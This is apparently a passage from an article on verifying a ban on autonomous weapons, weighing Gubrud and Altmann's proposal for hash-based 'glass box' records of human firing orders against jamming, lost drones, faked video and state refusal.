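If the weapon fired before the order, the order cannot have caused the shot. If the weapon's box has no code from a console, the state has to explain who gave the order.

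The hashes reveal nothing about targets or tactics, and Gubrud and Altmann say that a thief would get only "strings of gibberish". But their timestamps would show an enemy when and how often an army fires. Withholding the timestamps until after a war would reduce this risk but delay any inquiry. Inspectors would also have to register every remotely operated weapon, which would reveal how many the army has. A state could also refuse to produce a record, which would look suspicious but would not prove that the weapon had acted alone.

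The glass boxes partly solve the problem of software that changes after an inspection, because they record each use of the weapon, whatever software it had on the day of the visit. A state could still keep unregistered weapons or feed a box false images. Video is easier to fake now than it was in 2013, though a forger would have to finish the fake before the box computes the hash. Even an operator who approves whatever the screen proposes would leave a complete record of orders.

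Many attack drones destroy themselves when they hit, along with any recorder they carry. Jamming can stop the console's hash code from reaching the weapon, and artillery can destroy the console. If an army fires 1,000 drones and loses the records of 50, ten of those 50 could have been autonomous attacks without anyone knowing. The console could send a copy of each hash code to a distant store before the weapon fires, so that a copy would survive the loss of both machines. A treaty could also forbid a weapon to fire until it has received the code. Armies that turn to autonomy because of jamming would resist that rule most strongly, because jamming would then keep their weapons from firing.

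In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann propose adding routine inspections of factories, test sites and bases. They expect national intelligence services to detect any banned programme large enough to threaten another state's security. That expectation was more convincing when autonomous weapons seemed to need large, visible test programmes. The drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia reportedly carried a small commercial computer, and a workshop that fits such computers to drones is much harder to spot than a missile factory.

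The scheme would also need changes to fit the text states have negotiated in Geneva, which regulates autonomous weapons without requiring a human decision on each target. Inspectors would have to compare the commander's recorded limits with where, when and how often the weapon fired. That comparison requires the weapon's own data, so the loss of drones in battle would matter even more.

States respect some bans without inspections, and Gubrud and Altmann cite those on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. But many armies believe they need autonomous drones to win, which few believe about those weapons. Russia wants each state to choose its own methods of human control and is unlikely to admit foreign inspectors. As a more modest first step, each state could keep a hash-linked log and send the latest hash to a neutral body every hour. Nobody would have to visit a base or read the records,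 and the state could not rewrite older entries after a disputed strike without being found out.
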